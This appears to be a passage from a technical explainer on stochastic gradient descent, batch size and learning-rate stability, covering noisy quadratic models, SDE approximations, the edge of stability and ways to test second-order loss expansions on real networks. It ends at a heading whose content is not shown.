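*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning in which a language model answers mathematics problems and learns from the answers that a program marks as correct. It models Adam as dividing the whole gradient by its root-mean-square length, √(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B). The batches are 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the simple noise scale, so ignoring |G|² changes this length by less than 1%.

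Under the usual square-root rule for Adam, η = κ√B. With s² = tr(Σ), the expected decrease in loss per generated answer is then

κ|G|²/s − κ²tr(HΣ)/(2s²) − Bκ²GᵀHG/(2s²).

The first two terms do not depend on B. Larger batches take fewer but longer steps, which cover the same average distance per answer and lose the same amount of progress to noise. But the longer steps lose more progress to curvature along the gradient, which is the last term. Progress per answer therefore falls as the batch grows, and falls faster when κ is higher.

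The experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. At the lowest learning rate, runs that generated 4,096 answers at a time needed 1.4 times as many answers to reach 15% accuracy as runs that generated 512. At ten times that learning rate, the ratio was 2.3. Li and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so the support for the last term is indirect.

Li and colleagues also tested the prediction that the average distance per answer is independent of batch size. Without the usual limit on how far an update can shift the model, training eventually collapsed. It collapsed after 56 to 80 steps with batches of 4,096 and after 648 steps with batches of 512, but both had used roughly 30,000 to 50,000 answers. This fits the prediction if training collapses once the parameters have drifted a certain distance, as Li and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, halving the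 learning rate should double the number of answers before collapse. In a fit to all the runs without the limit, halving the rate raised the number by only about 60%.

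## Many steps of training

A training run repeats the noisy step thousands of times. Some errors cancel across steps and others add up, so an approximation that is very accurate for one step can be poor for a whole run. Most of the examples below use a quadratic loss, for which the one-step formula is exact, so any error in them comes from repeating the step.

### Constant noise near a minimum

Take one parameter with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. Suppose a batch gradient equals hθ plus noise with mean zero and variance σ²/B, the same for every θ. One step of SGD multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds a random displacement with variance η²σ²/B. If V is the mean of θ² before the step, its value afterwards is

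(1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B.

The first term shrinks old displacements and the second adds a new one. They balance when V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)), which gives a steady excess loss, ½hV, of

ησ²/(2B(2 − ηh)).

With h = σ² = B = 1 and η = 0.01, the noise in one step adds 0.00005 to the expected loss, but the steady excess loss is 0.0025 because the noise from about fifty earlier steps is still present at any time.

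If ηh is far below 2, the steady loss is close to ησ²/(4B), whatever the curvature. With the same noise, a flat direction therefore adds about as much steady loss as a sharp one, but takes longer to reach that level. At η = 0.1, the loss left over from the starting point halves about every 3 steps when h = 1 and every 346 steps when h = 0.01.

In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) built a noisy quadratic model of training from many such parameters. It repeats the calculation for each eigenvector of the Hessian and assumes that the noise covariance has the same eigenvectors. The model runs in seconds, and they could test its predictions on real networks.

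Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. At low learning rates this acts like raising η to η/(1 − β), which speeds up progress but raises the steady loss by the same factor. Momentum should therefore help with large batches and do nothing for small ones. Rescaling the gradient, as Adam does, should let increases in batch size keep helping up to larger sizes, and averaging the parameters over recent steps should lower the steady loss. In the paper's experiments, Adam and K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the curvature, did have much larger critical batch sizes than SGD with momentum.

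But a quadratic model has fixed curvature, which can hide a slow effect. Suppose the loss is ½sx², where the curvature s is also a parameter and only x has gradient noise. The slope with respect to s is ½x², which is never negative, so every step lowers s a little. The quadratic approximation at x = 0 has no slope in s and predicts that s never moves. With η = 0.01, σ²/B = 1 and s = 1, the average drop is 0.000025 per step. The total drop is negligible after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps s has fallen to about 0.7. This third-order effect accumulates because it always has the same sign, whereas the displacements in x keep cancelling.

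### Noise that grows with the error

Gradient noise usually depends on the parameters, even in linear regression with one feature. *Unlocking optimal batch size schedules using continuous-time control and perturbation theory* (Perko, 2023) splits the variance of this noise into a constant part, which comes from noise in the targets, and a part proportional to the squared distance from the best parameter.

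Consider the second part alone. Let the feature x be a standard Gaussian and the target exactly θ*x, and write e for θ − θ*. The loss is ½e², with curvature 1. A step multiplies e by 1 − ηm, where m is the average of x² over the batch. Since m has mean 1 and variance 2/B, each step multiplies the expected loss by

1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/B).

The expected loss falls only if η is below 2B/(B + 2). This limit is 0.67 for a batch of one, 1.6 for a batch of eight and 2 for the full batch. With constant noise, the limit was 2 at every batch size.

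At B = 1 and η = 1, the expected loss doubles at every step. Yet the logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies the loss averages about −0.83, so over a long run the loss shrinks by more than half per step. The table gives the factor per step for several learning rates, where the typical factor is the exponential of the average logarithm.

| Learning rate | Expected loss, batch of one | Typical loss, batch of one | Loss, full batch |
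|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.33 | 4 |

Both columns for a batch of one are correct. At η = 1, the loss rises in only 16% of steps, but an input of 3 multiplies the loss by 64. After 20 steps, the expected loss is about a million times its starting value, while the loss in a typical run has fallen to roughly a ten-millionth of its starting value. The runs responsible for the large average are so rare that a simulation of a million runs would almost certainly include none of them.

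When noise multiplies the error instead of adding to it, the average logarithm of the error predicts a single training run better than the expected loss, which averages over all possible runs. The expected loss still reflects the risk of spikes, but its growth rate is a poor measure of how often they occur.

In this example, the typical loss under single-example SGD shrinks at learning rates up to about 2.42, above the full-batch limit of 2. SGD therefore usually converges at some learning rates where noiseless gradient descent diverges.

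### Exact limits for mean-square stability

Mean-square stability means that the expected squared distance from a minimum does not grow. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) derived the exact learning-rate limit for this stability in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*. Their result holds for any number of parameters, provided that no single example's loss curves downward at the minimum. They replaced each example's loss with its own quadratic approximation, so batches differ in curvature as well as in slope.

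The exact limit involves a matrix with as many rows as the square of the number of parameters, which is far too large to compute for a network. They therefore also give a simpler upper bound. For a large dataset it is

2h/(h² + v/B),

where h is the largest curvature of the full loss and v is the variance, across examples, of the curvature in that direction. The regression example has h = 1 and v = 2, which gives 2B/(B + 2) again.

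They prove that a smaller batch never raises the limit. They also show that SGD has the same limit as a procedure that usually takes a full-batch step but takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B. This suggests that fairly small batches should behave almost like the full batch. In their experiments with small ReLU networks on MNIST, the curvature at the end of training was well below 2/η for the smallest batches but matched the full-batch limit for batches of about 32 examples or more.

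That number depends on the data. Suppose 1% of examples have a curvature of 100 in some direction and the rest have zero. The average curvature is 1, as in the regression example, but v is 99. With a batch of 32, the bound is 0.49, compared with 1.88 for the Gaussian feature.

If the model cannot fit every example exactly, the parameters keep wandering around the minimum instead of converging. In curved directions, their variance stays finite as long as the learning rate is below the same limit, and it falls as the learning rate falls. In directions with no curvature, they take a random walk, which leaves the loss unchanged but can alter the network's predictions.

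Mulayoff and Michaeli discuss earlier work on stability in probability, which concerns the behavior of most runs rather than the average over runs. This work predicts that SGD can converge at learning rates far above the full-batch limit, as in the regression example. They note that this was not seen in extensive experiments on networks, so the typical-run calculation for one parameter should not guide the choice of a learning rate.

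### Heavy tails

Now add noise with variance τ² to the regression targets. The error e no longer shrinks to zero, because each step adds a new displacement, which later steps occasionally multiply by a large factor. Below the stability limit, the steady excess loss is

ητ²/(2B(2 − η(1 + 2/B))).

For a batch size of one, this is 12% higher than the constant-noise formula gives at η = 0.1, and three times as high at η = 0.5.

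Above the limit, the variance is infinite, but the parameter can still settle into a steady distribution. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020) proved in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* that when it does, the distribution has a heavy tail, with the probability of an error larger than t falling like t^(−α), where α is the tail index. For one standard Gaussian feature, α is the positive number for which the mean of |1 − ηm|^α is 1.

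For a batch of one, α is 2 at η = 0.67 and falls as the learning rate rises. At η = 1 it is about 1.1, so the average error is finite but the average squared error is infinite. The average loss over such a run never converges, because a new spike eventually outweighs everything before it. Above η = 2.42, there is no steady distribution.

With d independent standard Gaussian features, their learning-rate limit for finite variance is 2B/(B + d + 1), where B is the batch size. For 1,000 features and a batch of 32, the limit is 0.062, far below the full-batch limit of 2. SGD is nearly as stable as full-batch training only when the batch is much larger than the number of features. The features and targets can both be Gaussian, so the heavy tails come entirely from repeated multiplication.

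A separate question is whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed when the parameters are held fixed. Şimşekli and colleagues reported in 2019 that measured gradient noise in networks looked heavy-tailed. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the measurement method can label Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. The method treats the entries of the gradient as independent samples from one distribution, so correlations between entries can look like heavy tails.

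They also replaced the noise of SGD with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 125, test accuracy was 89.3% with Gaussian noise and 89.4% with ordinary SGD, compared with 75.5% without noise. The covariance clearly mattered in this task, but the shape of the noise distribution beyond that made little difference. This does not settle the question for language models, because the estimated variance of BERT's gradient noise had still not converged after ten million samples.

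The criticism also applies to Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues' network experiments, where they estimated tail indices by treating all the weights in a layer as independent samples. Their proof for linear regression doesn't depend on such estimates, and it isn't a result about the gradient noise at fixed parameters.

### Modified losses

Another approach is to replace the discrete steps of training with a smooth path. Gradient flow moves the parameters continuously in the direction −G, and a time of η corresponds to one step of gradient descent. The gradient changes as the parameters move, so after time η the flow reaches about θ − ηG + ½η²HG, while gradient descent reaches θ − ηG.

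Gradient flow can reproduce the discrete step if we change the loss to

L + (η/4)|G|².

The gradient of the modified loss is G + ½ηHG, and the ½ηHG term cancels the discrepancy of ½η²HG. Barrett and Dherin derived this loss in 2021 and interpreted the term added to the original loss as a penalty that steers gradient descent away from steep regions.

The remaining error in each step is of order η³. Over T/η steps, for a fixed T, the errors add up to at most a constant times η². Cattaneo and Shigida's memoryless version of Adam has a similar guarantee. The constant can grow quickly with T, and the bound doesn't cover runs of 1/η² steps, over which the slow drift of curvature in the earlier example becomes large.

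On a quadratic loss with ηh = 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent shrink the parameter to 0.3487 of its starting value. The modified loss gives 0.3499, and ordinary gradient flow gives 0.368. The approximation fails at larger ηh. At ηh = 2.5, each step of gradient descent overshoots the minimum and leaves the parameter 1.5 times as far from it, but the modified loss predicts rapid convergence. Higher-order corrections don't help, because they form the series for −log(1 − ηh), which diverges once ηh exceeds 1.

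Smith and colleagues extended the method to SGD in 2021. They averaged over all possible orders of a fixed set of batches in one pass through the data, and found that the penalty contains the average of |g|² over batches instead of |G|². For random batches this adds roughly (η/4)tr(Σ)/B, so smaller batches receive a stronger penalty. The extra term depends on visiting each batch exactly once. If each batch is drawn independently, the modified loss contains only |G|², as in Perko's equations, and batch noise enters separately.

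The expansion leaves out terms of order (ηk)³, where k is the number of batches in the pass. With η = 0.1 and 390 batches, ηk is 39, so the expansion is reliable only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than 1/39.

### Stochastic differential equations

Modified losses describe a smooth path without any randomness. To keep the randomness, many researchers model SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

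dX = −G dt + (ηΣ/B)^(1/2) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any period is Gaussian with variance equal to the period's length. To leading order, the parameters' change over time η has the same mean and covariance as one SGD step.

For constant noise near a minimum, the SDE gives a steady excess loss of ησ²/(4B). This is accurate when ηh is small but only half the true value when ηh = 1, and the SDE does not reproduce the stability limit at ηh = 2. In the noiseless regression example, it predicts that the expected loss falls whenever η is below B. The predicted limit is therefore 1 for a batch of one, where the true limit is 0.67, and 8 for a batch of eight, where the true limit is 1.6. The SDE gets worse as the batch grows because it leaves out the squared length of the average step, which matters more when there is less noise.

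Perko shows that the rate at which the error shrinks with η also matters. Over T/η steps, the basic SDE has an error of order η, but so does gradient flow with no noise. The effect of batch noise on the expected loss is also of order η, so neither approximation is accurate enough to distinguish a good batch-size schedule from a bad one. Adding (η/4)|G|² to the loss in the SDE reduces the error to order η², which is enough to compare schedules.

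Li, Malladi and Arora raise the same problem with earlier proofs that SGD follows its SDE. These proofs require a very small learning rate, which in the worst case must shrink exponentially with the length of training. At such rates, SGD, its SDE and full-batch gradient descent all follow gradient flow, so the proofs can't explain any difference between them.

They designed a test for ordinary learning rates. It divides the learning rate by a whole number l, takes l times as many steps, and combines two batch gradients at each step with weights of

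(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to l, which multiplies the noise covariance by l. At l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD. As l grows, the distribution of the path approaches that of the SDE, with an error proportional to 1/l. If the results stay the same as l increases, the SDE is a good model of those results.

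In many common image-classification settings, the accuracy curves hardly changed. They did change for a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024, so the SDE had failed there. Li and colleagues had predicted this by comparing the noise with the gradient. They proved that, for networks with normalisation layers, SGD and its SDE can agree on the size of the weights, the gradient and the noise to within a given factor only if the noise is large enough relative to the gradient once training settles. For a factor of √2, the batch size must not exceed the simple noise scale. The test covers only accuracy curves, so two paths that pass it could still differ in other ways.

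Their work also includes an example in which the SDE fails because of the shape of the noise alone. Each example's gradient is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the parameter's value. Training starts from zero and uses T examples in batches of B, with a learning rate of Bη. The final parameter is −η times the sum of T independent Poisson numbers, so its distribution doesn't depend on B. The linear scaling rule, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, therefore works perfectly.

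The SDE replaces this sum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For T = 4, it gives the parameter a 2.3% chance of ending above zero, which is impossible because no gradient is negative. Lowering η rescales both distributions but doesn't bring them closer. The SDE still gives the correct expected value for any quadratic function of the parameter. The example also shows that success with the linear scaling rule is not evidence that SGD follows its SDE.

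### Training at the edge of stability

For a quadratic loss, full-batch gradient descent diverges in any direction with curvature above 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented that when networks are trained this way, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. If the curvature stayed 5% above 2/η, a quadratic model would instead predict that the displacement in the sharpest direction grows 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

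Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain what stops this growth with a third-order expansion. The loss ½sx² from earlier illustrates the mechanism if we add a term −as, with a positive, so that training can lower the loss by raising the curvature s. Gradient descent then gives

x → (1 − ηs)x and s → s + η(a − ½x²).

While x is small, the curvature s rises by ηa per step. Once s passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2a, s starts to fall, and once s is below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle begins again.

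With η = 0.01 and a = 1, the critical curvature is 200. If x is 0.01 when the curvature s reaches 200, s keeps rising to about 203 while x grows to about 5 in size, and then s falls to about 197. In a quadratic model with the curvature fixed at 203, x would double in size every 23 steps indefinitely.

In a network, let S be the largest curvature and x the displacement along its eigenvector. The third-order term adds ½x²∇S to the gradient G, so each step pushes the parameters towards lower curvature. The push depends on x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the minimum and successive pushes add up. With learning rate η, each step along −G raises S by about ηα, where α = −G·∇S, and the third-order term lowers it by about ½ηβx², where β = |∇S|². The two effects balance at x² = 2α/β. The loss can keep falling in the other directions, so gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were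 minimising the loss under the constraint S ≤ 2/η.

The theorem covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, about one cycle. In experiments with small networks, including a transformer, the predictions stayed accurate for much longer. The theory allows only one unstable direction at a time, and it assumes that training raises the curvature without explaining why. For some losses, especially the logistic loss, the fourth derivative was too large for the third-order expansion, so Damian and colleagues had to use a more general version of the equations.

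### The edge of stability with small batches

With SGD, the largest curvature settles below 2/η, and it settles lower with smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) adds gradient noise to the third-order model. The restoring effect still requires the average of x² to equal 2α/β, but noise now contributes part of that average, so the curvature settles at a lower value, where the oscillations would die out without noise.

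One can find this value from the steady-state calculation at the start of this section. Setting V = ησ²/(BS(2 − ηS)) equal to 2α/β, with S close to 2/η, gives

2/η − S ≈ ηβσ²/(4αB),

where σ² is the per-example gradient variance in the sharpest direction. This is the formula of Liao and colleagues, who derive it under the assumptions that α, β and the noise variance stay constant and that x² and S are nearly uncorrelated.

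The experiments used small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. In a fully connected network, the curvature settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50.

The formula predicts a gap proportional to 1/B, but the fitted power of B was −1.27, which Liao and colleagues call good agreement. The measured noise variance also fell faster than 1/B, with a power of −1.21. Sampling from a finite dataset explains only a little of this, since it would give a power of about −1.07 between batch sizes of 50 and 1,000. Liao and colleagues also scaled the predicted gap to match the measurement at B = 50, because α is hard to measure precisely, so their experiments support the trend but don't test the absolute size of the gap.

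Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, had looked for a power law in several kinds of networks and found none. The results disagree partly because they measured the gap from 2/η, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch curvature. Measured from 2/η, the gap in the fully connected network of Liao and colleagues would be 9.2 at B = 50 and −7.4 at B = 1,000, which no power law can fit. But Andreyev and Beneventano also found that the final curvature depends on the earlier course of training, which a formula with fixed α and β can't account for.

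They propose a different quantity, Batch Sharpness, which does settle near 2/η at every batch size they tried. It is

E[gᵀH_B g]/E|g|²,

where g is the gradient of a random batch and H_B is the Hessian of the same batch. If each batch loss is quadratic, an SGD step changes the loss on its own batch by −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. This averages to zero when Batch Sharpness equals 2/η. Training thus settles where a step, on average, no longer improves the loss on the batch that produced it.

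Using the full Hessian H in the numerator would not provide the same evidence, because by the one-step formula, E[gᵀHg]/|G|² equals 2/η whenever the expected loss has stopped changing. This happens even on a flat quadratic with a low learning rate, where noise alone keeps the parameters moving. To distinguish the two situations, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. Either change caused a large spike in the loss only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η.

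However, Batch Sharpness is not an exact stability limit. In the noiseless regression example it equals 1 + 4/B, so it reaches 2/η at η = 2B/(B + 4). For a batch of one, this is η = 0.4, but the expected loss still falls at learning rates up to 0.67. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that squared batch gradients grow exponentially when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η. In the regression example, scaling up the feature can make Batch Sharpness exceed 2/η by more than any such margin while the squared gradients still shrink, so the theorem seems to need a further condition. Their measurements don't depend on the theorem, but they cover only image classification, mostly with small subsets of the data.

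It is also unclear which kind of batch noise lowers the curvature. In the theory of Liao and colleagues, gradient noise alone is enough. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that random variation in the batch Hessian is essential, as it was for the limit of 2B/(B + 2). In their experiments, the curvature settled well below 2/η when they reweighted the examples at random, which varies both the gradient and the Hessian, but not when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients. However, the Gaussian noise they describe was either equally strong in all directions or had only the diagonal part of SGD's covariance. It may therefore have been much weaker than SGD's noise in the sharpest direction, and only noise in that direction enters the formula of Liao and colleagues.

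Momentum lowers the curvature limit for small batches and raises it for large ones. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports a threshold of 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, where β is the momentum coefficient. For β = 0.9, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η. The small-batch threshold is the same as for plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), which is also the effective rate in the noisy quadratic model. The large-batch threshold is the usual limit for noiseless momentum on a quadratic loss. A learning rate that is stable with large batches can therefore be far too high for small ones, even where the full-batch curvature is the same.

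## How to test an expansion on a real model

Unlike the examples so far, a real network has no exact answer to compare the expansion against. Anyone who can calculate its loss and gradient can still measure the second-order term and the true effect of the noise, then increase the noise until the two disagree.

### Measuring the second-order term

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Hutchinson's method estimates its trace without calculating them, by averaging zᵀHz over random vectors z whose entries are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. This works because zᵀHz is the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs, and the mean of zᵢzⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average is tr(H). Gaussian entries also work, as *PyHessian* (2019) notes. For zero-mean noise with any covariance C, the perturbations ξ can serve as the random vectors, because ½ξᵀHξ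 averages to ½ tr(HC).

Computing the product Hz requires only gradients. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) calculate the gradient at θ + εv and at θ − εv, subtract the second from the first, and divide by 2ε. They used this method on a language model with about 120 billion parameters. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. In theory, the best ε for a vector of length 1 is about 0.001 to 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. But on a model with 160 million parameters, the largest eigenvalues stood out only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, so trying several values is worthwhile. A vector of n signs has length √n, so it needs rescaling to length 1 first.

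For independent noise of equal variance, only the diagonal of H matters, so ignoring the curvature between layers doesn't change the second-order term. Ignoring it is risky for batch noise, which is correlated across layers. When Granziol and Juarev dropped the curvature between layers in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error in the Hessian-vector products was about 94% of their length.

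The number of random vectors needed depends on how many directions share the curvature. A rough count is r = tr(H)²/tr(H²), and with m Gaussian vectors the relative standard error is √(2/(mr)). Sign vectors do at least as well. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) points out that the stored products Hz also give tr(H²), as the average of |Hz|². If 50 directions have curvature 2 and the rest are flat, r is 50, and the error is 20% with one vector and 2% with 100, the number used in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023).

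If no eigenvalue is negative, r is at least 1, so 2/ε² vectors are enough for a relative standard error of ε, however many parameters there are. *Hutch++* (2020) gives a bound with the same 1/ε² dependence. Only convex losses have Hessians with no negative eigenvalues, although *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020) states that all Hessians meet this condition. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-parameter model. If positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel, r can be far below 1 and the relative error can be very large.

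### Measuring the true change in pairs

The next step is to draw a perturbation ξ, average the losses at θ + ξ and θ − ξ, and subtract L(θ). All three losses should use the same examples, with any other randomness switched off. Odd-order terms in ξ have opposite signs at the two points, so they cancel, leaving ½ξᵀHξ plus terms of fourth order and above.

In the example with 50 curved directions, if the gradient has length 1 and σ is 0.001, the second-order effect is 0.00005, but the linear term in a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.001. Measuring the effect to within 1% would take about four million single draws, but only about 400 pairs.

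Granziol and Juarev also prove that L(θ + ξ) + L(θ − ξ) − 2L(θ) equals a weighted average of the curvature term ξᵀHξ along the line from θ − ξ to θ + ξ. The weight is highest at θ and falls linearly to zero at the ends. The test therefore compares the curvature at θ with the average curvature over the whole range of the noise, including any kinks that the software's Hessian omits.

Pairing is correct only for symmetric noise, because it deletes the third-order term, which is part of the true effect when the noise is skewed. For skewed noise, the test should use single draws and subtract Gᵀξ from the loss change at each draw, which removes the linear term without changing the average. For batch noise in an SGD step, G and H should be calculated at the noiseless endpoint θ − ηG. Otherwise the remainder includes errors from the noiseless step, which do not shrink as the batch grows.

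Curvature can be estimated from loss values alone, without Hessian-vector products. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) fits a parabola to 50 losses along each random direction, and on two test functions the estimate converged about as fast as Hutchinson's method. But the fit is only valid where the loss is nearly quadratic, which is what the test is meant to check, so the displacements used in the fit must be much smaller than the noise.

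Small displacements can also make curvature estimates unreliable. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimated the curvature of language models from the losses at θ + εz, θ and θ − εz. Across 8,000 perturbations in one training step, the estimates ranged from hugely negative to hugely positive. They attribute this to the shape of the loss, but rounding error could explain some of it. At ε = 0.001, dividing by ε² turns an error of 0.001 in the combined losses into an error of 1,000 in the curvature.

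### Varying the size of the noise

To test the expansion, we can repeat the measurement at several noise levels, preferably with the same directions, and plot the ratio of the change in loss to the variance against the variance. If s is the total variance, the expansion is a·s + b·s² + …, so the ratio is a + b·s + …. The intercept is the second-order coefficient, and the slope is the next coefficient.

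For the earlier joint loss of a million parameters, 1 − exp(−‖θ‖²/2), the second-order formula predicts a ratio of 0.5 at every noise level.

| Total variance s | Exact change in loss | Change divided by s | Factor by which the formula's error falls when s is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0488 | 0.488 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.181 | 0.453 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.216 | 3.1 |
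| 16 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 2.3 |

A line through the first two ratios has an intercept of 0.499 and a slope of −0.115, close to the true values of 0.5 and −0.125. Including the third ratio makes the slope less accurate, because the plot has started to curve by that point.

The last column is a separate check. When the expansion works, the leading error is proportional to s², so halving the variance or doubling the batch size divides it by four. If the error changes by a different factor, that indicates a problem.

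| Fall in the error when the variance is halved | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Fourfold | The next term of the expansion |
| 2.8-fold | A corner in the second derivative, as in \|θ\|³ at zero |
| Twofold | A wrong value of ½ tr(HC), for instance because the Hessian omits kinks, or noise so large that the loss has levelled off |
| 1.4-fold | A kink at θ itself |

In *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024), Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues used a similar procedure on the language model Llama 3.1 8B to predict the damage from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. They added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, at 15 levels, and fitted the rise in perplexity as a constant times the relative variance. They then added up the predicted rises across layers to predict the quantised model's perplexity. The prediction was close to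 the measured perplexity above 3 bits per weight but diverged below that. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that when the expansion fails in this way, ranking methods by the error of a single layer may give the opposite order to ranking them by the whole model's perplexity.

The test works better on the loss than on perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss and curves upward even when the loss follows the formula exactly. For example, if perplexity starts at 5.6, a rise of 0.5 in the loss increases it to 9.2, while a linear approximation would give 8.4.

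### Sampling error and rare perturbations

The standard error is the standard deviation across pairs divided by the square root of the number of pairs. In the example with 50 curved directions, one pair has an error of 20%, so 400 pairs reduce the error to 1%, which is enough to detect a remainder that is 5% of the second-order term. Halving the noise variance halves that percentage, so detecting the remainder equally clearly takes four times as many pairs. Subtracting ½ξᵀHξ from each pair's change greatly reduces the number of pairs needed, because it cancels the quadratic part in each draw and leaves only the remainder.

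The standard error doesn't account for perturbations that are missing from the sample. If one draw in 1,000 reaches a region that adds 1 to the average loss, as in the earlier example, 100 pairs have an 82% chance of missing that region. If they miss it and the loss is quadratic everywhere else, the measured change agrees with the formula and the standard error looks small.

If none of m independent draws reaches a region, its probability is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Even 3,000 draws without a hit would not rule out a region like this one. Testing with larger noise is more effective. Along a given direction, only about one Gaussian draw in 16,000 lands four or more standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. Doubling σ turns that distance into two standard deviations, which about one draw in 22 reaches.

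### Using SGD's own fluctuations

Training can also supply the perturbations. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, considers SGD after it has settled into a steady state, where averages no longer change from step to step. One step changes |θ|² by −2ηθ·g + η²|g|², where g is the batch gradient. This must average to zero, so

average of θ·G = ½η × average of |g|².

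This first relation holds for any loss and any noise, and Yaida uses it to check whether training has settled. Applying the same argument to the loss gives the second relation,

average of |G|² = ½η × average of gᵀHg + higher-order terms.

If the Hessian and the average of ggᵀ are constant, the average of |G|² is proportional to η. Yaida therefore trained networks at a series of learning rates and checked whether the relationship was linear. It was linear up to about η = 0.01 for a small fully connected network on MNIST, but already non-linear near 0.001 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The second network used momentum of 0.9, which at low learning rates acts like a tenfold increase in η, so the gap between the two networks is smaller than it looks.

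The plot can curve even if the loss is quadratic. For a quadratic loss with constant batch noise, the earlier steady-state formula gives an average |G|² proportional to η/(2 − ηh), which is 11% above the straight line at ηh = 0.2. Measuring gᵀHg directly would avoid this ambiguity, because for a quadratic loss the second relation holds exactly without its higher-order terms, even if the noise varies.

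The method also requires training long enough to reach a steady state. Yaida trained for hundreds of passes through the data at each low learning rate, discarded the first half of each run, and added weight decay to stop the weights from growing indefinitely. A language model that sees its data only once, with the loss still falling, never reaches a steady state.

### Injecting noise during training

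Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics*, attach an extra unit to a network that outputs random numbers of variance σ², and let training adjust its outgoing weights. To second order, each step multiplies such a weight by 1 − ησ²h, where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to the activation it feeds. (Their general formula has an extra factor of ½, which they compensate for by doubling the curvature in their linear example.)

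They found four regimes as the noise increased. In the first, the weights drift randomly and barely affect training. In the second, the weights decay exponentially. In the third, which begins once ησ²h exceeds 2, the weights overshoot and grow, but the network can recover if this growth lowers the curvature. In the fourth, the noise is stronger still and training fails.

Small ReLU networks trained on images of clothing showed the same four regimes, at somewhat different noise levels. The four regimes also occur in a linear model for which the second-order expansion is exact, so their appearance in these networks is not evidence that the expansion is accurate there. A more direct test would be to check whether doubling σ² doubles the decay rate. This would require large batches, because the linear term averages out only as 1/√B within a batch of size B.

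### Does the gradient noise stay constant?

Many results for whole training runs assume a constant Σ, an assumption that can also be tested. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) moved untrained OLMo2 language models in random directions and measured the gradient variance at 50 distances. They fitted the variance as a constant plus a power of the distance. The exponent was 0.98 for the 100-million-parameter model, 1.38 for the 600-million-parameter model and 1.49 for the 1-billion-parameter model. According to these fits, the variance doubles at distances of about 230, 430 and 530, respectively.

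A second-order expansion of the variance predicts a power of 2, because the linear term cancels over random directions. The measured powers are lower, which suggests that the expansion fails over much of the measured range. However, the measurements start from random weights and don't follow the path of training, so they don't show how fast the noise changes during a real run.

Measurements from real runs also depend on the training settings. Aach and colleagues found that the simple noise scale of one GPT-style model varied by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16 at a fixed batch size. Among well-tuned runs, it changed in almost the same way during training for batches from about 130,000 to 2 million tokens. To test the 1/B law, one should freeze the parameters and compare the gradient variance at two batch sizes. Otherwise the batch size also affects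 which parameters training reaches, which may be why Gray and colleagues did not see the predicted response when they changed the batch size mid-run.

### What to use when the test fails

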